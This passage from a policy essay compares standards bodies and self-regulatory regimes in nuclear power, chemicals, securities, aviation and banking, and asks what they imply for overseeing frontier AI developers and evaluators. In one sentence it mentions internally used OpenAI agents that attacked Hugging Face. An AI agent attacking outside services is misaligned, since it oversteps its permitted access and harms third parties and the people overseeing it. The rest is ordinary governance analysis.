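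A patient company could still enrol its voters a year ahead. The association has also guarded against that by making the members' vote advisory. An official explained at the 2024 meeting that the Standards Council would base its decision on the entire record, according to the transcript in NFPA (2024). Organised interests are still involved, however. The sprinkler industry's association, NFSA, had more than 90 members and staff on NFPA committees in 2026, and its guide advised voting to keep one sprinkler requirement and extend another. NFSA may be right about fire safety, but its industry also has a commercial interest in selling sprinklers.

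The association eventually approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. An AI company whose product was kept out of a standard for that long would probably fail before the product was approved.

### When the standards body is liable

Controlling how people interpret a standard can be as valuable as controlling its wording. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) learned this from its boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a version that included a time delay.

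The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how a company used a standards body against a competitor. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply himself and avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee by calling it unofficial. The reply implied that such devices were unsafe, and a staff member signed it on ASME letterhead without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it against Hydrolevel, which later sold all its assets except its lawsuit for scrap value.

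The Supreme Court held ASME liable, although ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers trusted the letter because it carried ASME's reputation, and ASME was in the best position to stop volunteers from misusing that reputation. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible. Its own inquiry had cleared everyone without discovering who helped write the question. Congress has since limited the damages that standards bodies face if they notify the government, but not the damages that participating companies face.

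The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends committee members who have conflicts of interest, provided the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. Disclosing employers would not have been enough in this case, because the crucial secret was who had written the letter. An AI standards body will face similar questions, such as whether a newcomer's method of blocking dangerous answers satisfies a test. It should publish every question with its drafter's name, and nobody who works for the company asking or for a direct competitor should write the reply.

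### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act states general requirements, and the European Commission asks the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that fill in the details. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it has met the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). These harmonised standards concern high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and do not set the main duties of frontier developers.

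The standards are late. They were requested in May 2023 and originally due in April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already involved would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if its public consultation, called the enquiry, went well.

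One standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the first request. Others are further behind. The draft on record-keeping reached its enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a due date more than 15 months before that, and a publication date of May 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard for January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed the risk management standard as a draft in 2026.

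Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Tying the duties to the standards gives companies that oppose them a reason to slow the standards committee down. The final date limits what those companies can gain by stalling, so it is the most valuable part of the proposal.

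It is hard to find out who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted more than half of the joint AI committee's members as employees of companies or consultancies. It complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. CEN and CENELEC reply that the committee has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including small companies, academics and campaign groups. Both claims can be true, because a charity that sends one volunteer counts as a participant but cannot match a company that sends paid staff to every meeting.

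When asked for the experts' affiliations, the European Commission replied that it held no documents showing them, so it could not settle the dispute. It has put real expertise into checking the text, with seven officials observing the committee and about a dozen examining all the drafts in February 2025. But it may not dictate the technical content. Its main power is to refuse to cite a finished standard, which gets harder to do as the deadline approaches. Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would cost almost nothing and let outsiders spot a one-sided committee before it finished its work.

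### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a quicker method for general-purpose models, including those of frontier developers. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand participants commented. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the Commission endorsed the code.

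Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can show that they meet their legal duties by following the code, and the Commission focuses on whether they do so. Other developers have the same duties but must show compliance another way. Signing does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, but it is still useful because the Commission can now fine developers that break the law.

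The code took less than ten months to write, although it missed its legal deadline by about ten weeks. Its drafting also avoided the weakness in *Allied Tube*, because developers could comment but could not outvote the experts. Campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops with the experts, while smaller organisations did not. The workshops gave developers extra influence, but much less than a vote would have. For a first set of rules in a fast-moving field, independent drafters with a public consultation are probably a better choice than a full standards committee.

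### American drafts and the Frontier Model Forum

The United States has no equivalent to the European code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes technical guidelines that companies are free to ignore. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff learn things from the tests that few other officials know, but a developer unhappy with a guideline could stop cooperating.

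NIST can also start a formal standard. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) lets its information technology laboratory do this through a canvass, in which the laboratory sends a draft to interested parties and collects their votes. In 2025 NIST also began preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public comments and hands to a standards body. Both methods let public employees write the first version, which is an advantage because committee members usually find it easier to amend a text than to replace it.

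The Frontier Model Forum can move faster than a formal standards body because only developers belong to it. Its papers on testing and security do not go through a formal body's votes and appeals. They are a useful starting point for standards, since the Forum's members know more about frontier models than anyone else. But if insurers or cloud companies began to require compliance with one of these papers, a start-up that had no say in it could argue that the Forum lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court described in *Allied Tube*. The Forum should send its drafts to an open standards body or to NIST before anyone treats them as requirements.

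### Is consensus too slow?

The strongest argument against standards bodies is that AI changes faster than committees can agree. If a committee revised a test every three years, as the NFPA does with its electrical code, developers would have replaced the models it was written for long before the next edition. The European delays support this objection. But some parts of an AI standard change slowly, such as who may run a test, what access testers get and how they report results. A committee can settle these by consensus and leave the test questions and pass marks to a smaller group that updates them every few months.

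An interim specification can cover a new danger while the full committee works. The NFPA had a procedure for this in 1980. Indian Head used it to request temporary approval of its conduit, and Allied opposed the request at every stage. The association refused because the matter was not urgent enough. An interim procedure therefore needs different decision-makers from the main one. For AI, a panel of testers with no financial ties to developers could issue a specification within weeks.

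Speeding up a standard makes the process less fair. If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they still hold a public enquiry but leave the comments for the next version of the standard. A company that wants the presumption of conformity could then have to follow a text with known mistakes. That is tolerable if the next version comes soon, so a rushed standard should have a fixed review date, perhaps a year after publication. It should also stay in force until a replacement is ready, so that companies that dislike it can't just wait for it to expire.

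The most important remedy is a public authority that can write the rule if the committee fails. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect as a harmonised standard if a standards body refuses a request, misses the deadline or delivers inadequate work. This power also changes how companies behave on the committee. Suppose the authority's own rule would cost a developer 30, and having no rule would cost it nothing. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the authority will act, stalling has an expected cost of 6, so the developer should accept any standard that costs less than that. If it thinks the chance is 80%, it should accept any standard that costs less than 24.

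Companies will believe the threat only if the authority has the staff to write a rule and the will to publish it. When the high-risk standards ran late, the Commission proposed a postponement, which may have led companies to conclude that q is low. An authority could make its threat more believable by publishing a draft of its own rule on the day it asks for a standard, with the date the draft will take effect if the committee has not finished.

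## What self-regulatory codes achieved in other industries

A standard changes little unless someone checks whether companies follow it and acts when they do not. Some industries have taken on much of this work themselves. American nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers have each regulated their own members for decades, with very different results.

### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

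On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that safe operation required more than obeying federal rules, and urged the industry to write and enforce stricter standards of its own. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator belongs to it.

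The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other operators to each plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that visits were about 17 months apart. The team compares the plant with objectives that go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

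INPO has no legal power to order improvements, so it pressures executives. At a closed annual meeting, chief executives see every plant's score, and the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. If that fails, INPO goes to the company's board. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, list leadership changes and shutdowns among the possible results.

Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor ratings. The operators jointly sponsor an insurer that covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement electricity. The insurer receives INPO's reports, and a plant's rating affects its premium. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which makes membership effectively mandatory.

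INPO also has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, fines their owners and can shut plants down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing report, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

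The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each chief executive therefore had a selfish reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. Federal law strengthens that interest by making every operator contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. But Rees did not think this shared interest was enough. As King and Lenox summarise his work, INPO also had few members, economic regulation limited competition among them, and the NRC acted as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

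American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees credits INPO with much of the reduction in accident risk. It probably did help, but we can't tell from these figures how much, because every operator joined and there were no outsiders to compare them with. Over the same years, the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants.

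Output is a poor measure of safety, since a plant that puts off a necessary shutdown produces more. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The leak had gone on for years while INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant.

INPO's work also led the NRC to do less itself. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants, then cut this to three to six plants a year because INPO was doing similar and more thorough inspections. Those teams had also checked how well INPO did its job. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections by 1991. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not publish a warning because INPO had already told the operators privately, so people living near the plants were less likely to hear of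 the hazard.

INPO's officials argued that publicity would make staff less candid and push companies to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. That is plausible for interviews and ratings, but it does not justify keeping a hazard secret, and GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and complained that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. INPO's members may therefore have had less to fear from the NRC than Rees's comparison of it to a gorilla suggests.

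### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which King and Lenox date to October 1989. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, and all of them had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

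The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that a plan to use less office paper could have satisfied this rule. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel members, but by the time of the study it had not expelled any for breaking the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how rivals may punish each other.

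King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used a federal inventory of plants' self-reported toxic emissions, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol.

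Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its line of business and the year, and compared the prediction with what it reported:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

Suppose a plant's emissions fall from 130 to 120 while the predicted emissions for a similar plant fall from 100 to 85. The plant is cleaner than before, but its relative emissions have risen from 30 to 35 because similar plants improved faster.

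Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, this comparison could draw only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up pollution cuts, but only weak evidence that it slowed them.

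The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990 among non-members, but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. They also admit that members might have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The study measured only emissions, so it doesn't show whether members got better at preventing accidents or preparing for them.

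*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two general problems with industry codes that could explain the result. The first is adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join to benefit from the other members' reputations. The second is moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort once membership protects it from criticism. A shared membership badge can also make it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one.

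The association later replaced the codes with a standard management system, and from 2005 it required members to get outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were.

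Certification may still have a modest benefit, which a study of this size could miss because serious accidents are rare. But an auditor can only hold a company to the standard as written, and a company can have an impressive management system and an unsafe plant. The NRC learned this at Davis-Besse in the 1980s, when a team examined the plant's management and missed the potential for the equipment failures that followed. The NRC then began inspecting safety equipment in detail.

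The American Chemistry Council still defends the programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and sulphur oxides by 39% relative to output. Without figures for non-members over the same years, readers cannot tell whether the programme caused the reductions. King and Lenox (2000) set out to make that comparison for an earlier period.

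### Securities: from the NASD to FINRA

Stockbrokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939, a year after Congress passed a law allowing such associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1983 Congress required nearly all securities traders to join a self-regulatory organisation. The NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

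FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, punishes violations, and holds its own disciplinary hearings, where it also applies federal law. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* describes a recent case in which an online broker agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it had not properly checked the quality of its customers' trades. FINRA has limited ability to collect fines through the federal courts, but brokers pay because those that refuse can lose the right to work in the industry.

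The SEC can add to, change or delete any FINRA rule, and reviews FINRA's penalties when a firm appeals. This gives the government a large inspection force that brokers pay for. But because brokers must join FINRA, researchers have no comparable group of non-members, and FINRA's overall effect is as hard to measure as INPO's.

Self-regulation's failures are easier to document than its successes. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and economists noticed in 1994 that many dealers avoided the odd eighths. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. A customer buying 1,000 shares could pay $125 extra for each additional eighth. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulatory body, had seen warning signs years earlier and failed to investigate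 properly. The NASD owned the market at the time, and the dealers had great influence over its committees.

Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, had been chairman of Nasdaq. The brokerage industry's self-regulatory bodies, the NASD and then FINRA, examined his brokerage repeatedly without uncovering the fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their authority. The SEC, the public agency that oversees them, also missed it despite receiving detailed tips. A public authority overseeing a self-regulatory body therefore helps only if it follows up on the information it receives.

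### The challenge in *Alpine Securities*

A long dispute between FINRA and one brokerage, Alpine Securities, has tested how much power a private body may hold. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA accused Alpine in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a FINRA panel barred the firm and ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine sued that October, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power unconstitutionally. In April 2023 FINRA tried to expel the firm through a faster procedure, alleging more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop its misconduct.

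In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules to comply. Alpine's broader arguments went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of its eight claims on 23 April 2026, ruling that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC control. She found that Alpine had to take the eighth claim, about its right to a jury trial, directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

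Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. FINRA keeps its powers for now, but courts have not settled whether those powers are constitutional. In June 2026 a different appeals court ruled that FINRA could discipline a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trials without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

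A second case in the Washington appeals court raises the same issue. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free markets, filed a brief supporting a broker whom FINRA had disciplined. It argues that FINRA is really a government agency whose officials were never lawfully appointed. It adds that Congress could use similar non-profit bodies to evade *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 Supreme Court decision that let the president dismiss the heads of agencies Congress had made independent.

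Howell answered that the SEC controls FINRA at every important step. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled. He has a point about individual cases, but the SEC does have the power to rewrite FINRA's rules.

Under these rulings, the AI body that Hassabis proposed on FINRA's model would have a weaker legal position the more freedom it had from the government. Congress could let it test models and investigate developers, but a federal agency should approve any decision to shut a developer out of the market before it takes effect. That agency would need its own technical staff, or its approval would be the formality that Kennedy describes.

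### Conditions that separate the cases

The three cases differ on five conditions, and the last column of the table gives the position of frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Securities | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Partial |
| Observable conduct | Yes, through inspections inside plants | Emissions were public, but compliance with the codes was not | Mostly, since trades leave records | Released models, but little internal work |
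| Compulsory membership | In practice, through insurance | Only for members of the association | Yes, by law | No |
| Real sanctions | Higher premiums, pressure on boards, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Fines and expulsion | Almost none for breaking a voluntary code |
| Public authority able to take over | NRC | None that enforced the codes | SEC | Partly in the EU, not in the United States |

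Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, because nuclear power and securities both had compulsory membership, sanctions and a strong regulator. King arrived at a similar list of conditions after further research. He writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, check compliance impartially and give members a forum for changing the rules.

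**Shared reputation.** Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. AI developers have some of the same motive, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they also compete on reputation. Anthropic recruits staff partly by appearing safer than its rivals, so it can gain when another developer looks careless. Nuclear operators competed little in INPO's first years, because most sold electricity in separate territories and lost nothing by helping a neighbour. INPO still survived when many electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s, which suggests that such a body can withstand rivalry once it is well established.

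Lawmakers could strengthen the common interest by copying the nuclear industry's shared liability. If four developers split a loss of 100 equally, each loses 25 from a rival's accident instead of nothing, which gives it a reason to report a careless rival. But each also loses only 25 from its own accident instead of 100, so it has less reason to be careful. The developer that causes the harm should therefore pay first, as nuclear operators do through their own insurance, and the others should contribute only to what remains.

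**Observable conduct.** Frontier AI meets this condition for released models, which anyone can test. It mostly fails for training and for agents that developers use internally, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would help, although much depends on who pays them. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few industries have to publish comparable data. Before a code begins, a regulator should therefore collect incident reports in a common format from every frontier developer, including those that refuse to join. Researchers could then find out whether the code works, which they still cannot do for INPO.

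No developer has to join an AI safety body. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The developers most likely to stay out of a demanding code are those it would restrict most. An undemanding code may attract developers that want the reputation that comes with membership, as Responsible Care seems to have done with chemical companies. A statute requiring membership would solve both problems. Insurers could apply some of the same pressure by refusing to cover developers that no competent body inspects, but frontier developers, unlike nuclear operators, are not required by law to carry liability insurance.

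Developers that break a voluntary code risk little beyond bad publicity. They could agree to fine each other or to deny computing power to a member that breaks the code, but a joint refusal to deal with a rival could violate antitrust law. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, mostly avoids this problem because Congress gave it disciplinary duties and the SEC supervises its work. An AI body would need similar legal backing before its members could safely agree to penalties.

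**A public authority able to take over.** In Europe, the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties against developers whether or not they have signed the code of practice. The United States has no equivalent of the NRC or the SEC for AI. The federal centre that tests frontier models does so only with developers' agreement, and it could not take over if a self-regulatory body failed. This is the most serious gap. A shared reputation cannot create a regulator, but a regulator can supply much of what else is missing by making membership compulsory, demanding information and imposing penalties.

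A voluntary code for American AI developers would therefore start much closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It would also have no equivalent of the public emissions data that let King and Lenox discover the problem.

### Codes that delay laws

Some companies adopt codes to avoid regulation. King and Lenox note that the chemical association was originally formed to protect its members from harmful regulation. Basta, writing in the trade press, mentions the view that Responsible Care began as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation" after Bhopal, though he praises what it became. If that was the aim, it failed at first, since Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

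The programme was more useful to the industry after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when legislators feared that terrorists would target chemical plants. In June 2002 the association added a compulsory security code to Responsible Care. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the association's reply to Lenox's research, in which it cited this code and its outside verification as proof of progress. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to regulate security at chemical plants. The industry opposed it, partly by pointing to the voluntary work already under way, and the bill never became law. Congress did not give the government power to set security rules for high-risk plants until 2006.

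The code probably made many members' plants more secure during those four years, and it was only one reason the bill failed. But most of the country's high-risk plants belonged to companies outside the association, so the delay left those plants without a code or a law. The carmakers' joint work on pollution controls carried a similar risk, because a shared programme can make an industry look active while progress slows.

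A legislature can still learn from a code which requirements companies are able to meet. Lawmakers who welcome a code from AI developers should keep drafting their own bill while the code is in effect, and include the code's most useful provisions so that developers who haven't signed it have to follow them too.

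## Choosing who checks compliance and who pays them

The job of checking an AI developer could go to a government inspector, an auditor the developer hires, an evaluator who works inside the developer, or a government-licensed private overseer that competes for clients.

| Design | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | The agency | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The agency, and the public where the law says so | The agency, if a statute gives it the power |
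| Auditors hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and others if a contract or law requires it | Usually only the developer |
| Embedded evaluators, as of late 2026 | The developer, by inviting them | Donors or the developer | The evaluators, and the public after redactions | Only the developer |
| Licensed private overseers | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer | The overseer and the government | The overseer or the government, depending on the statute |

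A legislature can mix these designs. Bank examiners, for instance, are government inspectors who work inside banks. Government inspectors are the strongest choice in principle because they do not need the developer's business and can have legal authority. But they also have to understand frontier models, and few people in public service do. Private checkers can supply that expertise, but they may be lenient with a developer that pays them or can dismiss them.

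### The Gujarat audit experiment

Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors, who knew they could lose the next job if they reported honestly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment that removed this pressure at some of the plants.

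The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- auditors could not choose their plants, because the researchers assigned them at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee;
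- independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, chosen at random;
- in the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. They recorded 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% broke it in the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator seldom punished the others severely.

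Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The difference therefore did not come from selecting more honest auditors.

Since the researchers made the four changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The result carries over to AI only in part. An auditor can measure smoke with a standard instrument, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. If there were only five frontier developers and three competent evaluators, an evaluator assigned at random would expect to meet the same developer again soon and might not want to offend it. The central pool and the repeat measurements should still work in a market that small. A second team could rerun a random sample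 of the first team's tests, without telling the first team in advance which ones.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. Boeing paid them under both systems.

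Competition can weaken such an arrangement, as the 737 MAX showed. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient model from Airbus. It wanted airlines to be able to switch their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training. The MAX had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

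The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known of problems and had not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and made it unlawful to interfere with their work.

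American air travel had become extremely safe during decades when manufacturers' employees did much of the certifying, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA could not have hired enough engineers to replace those employees. But it is hard for an employee to delay a delivery when their manager has promised the customer a date. An AI developer's safety team is in the same position when it decides whether a model meets a legal requirement. The team's tests are valuable evidence, but someone outside the company should decide whether they are good enough.

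### Examiners inside banks

American regulators keep permanent teams of examiners on the largest banks, and many have worked from desks in the banks' offices. They read internal reports, question managers and tell the bank what to fix. Their findings are normally confidential, which lets managers be frank without alarming depositors. If a bank does not respond, the regulator can fine it, remove its managers or restrict its business. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing between 2018 and 2025, after the bank's staff opened accounts that customers never asked for. A temporary cap on a developer's computing power would be a similar penalty, harsher than a fine but milder than closing the company.

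Bank examiners had access and strong powers before the 2008 financial crisis, but they were not forceful. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told a Senate committee that William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called him in the spring of 2009 to commission a study of systemic risk (Beim, 2014). The staff who spoke to Beim described "excessive deference" to banks, which made supervisors slower to look for problems and less forceful in following them up. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in" (PropertyCasualty360, 2014). Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from his report, and he refused.

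Examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped, as Bloomberg News reported from the same study. This belief is reasonable because examiners need managers to explain the bank's records, but it becomes harmful when they drop a finding to protect the relationship. Examiners also told Beim that it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their superiors gave them too little support (CU Times, 2014).

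Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would ask awkward questions. In 2012 it dismissed Carmen Segarra, a new examiner, after seven months. Segarra said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman Sachs lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. She had secretly recorded meetings, and after the recordings became public, a U.S. senator complained in *Senate Hearing 113-570* that it seemed to be "back to business as usual" at the bank.

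Beim's study is good evidence of deference but weaker evidence that placing examiners inside the banks caused it. Regulators who worked outside the banks also missed the crisis, as did a great many economists outside government. Still, the people he interviewed described a mechanism that would affect any embedded checker. A regulator can counter it by moving examiners to another company every few years and having their findings reviewed by colleagues who have never met the company's staff. Managers also have to back an examiner when the company complains.

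### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators at AI developers have the access of bank examiners but none of their legal powers. In September, Amodei gave them three tasks: to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

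Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that no company has deployed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, more widely than Accenture. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of it. The company as a whole could afford to lose Anthropic as a client, but the managers of its evaluation unit might feel that they could not, and so might colleagues whose business is installing Claude for customers.

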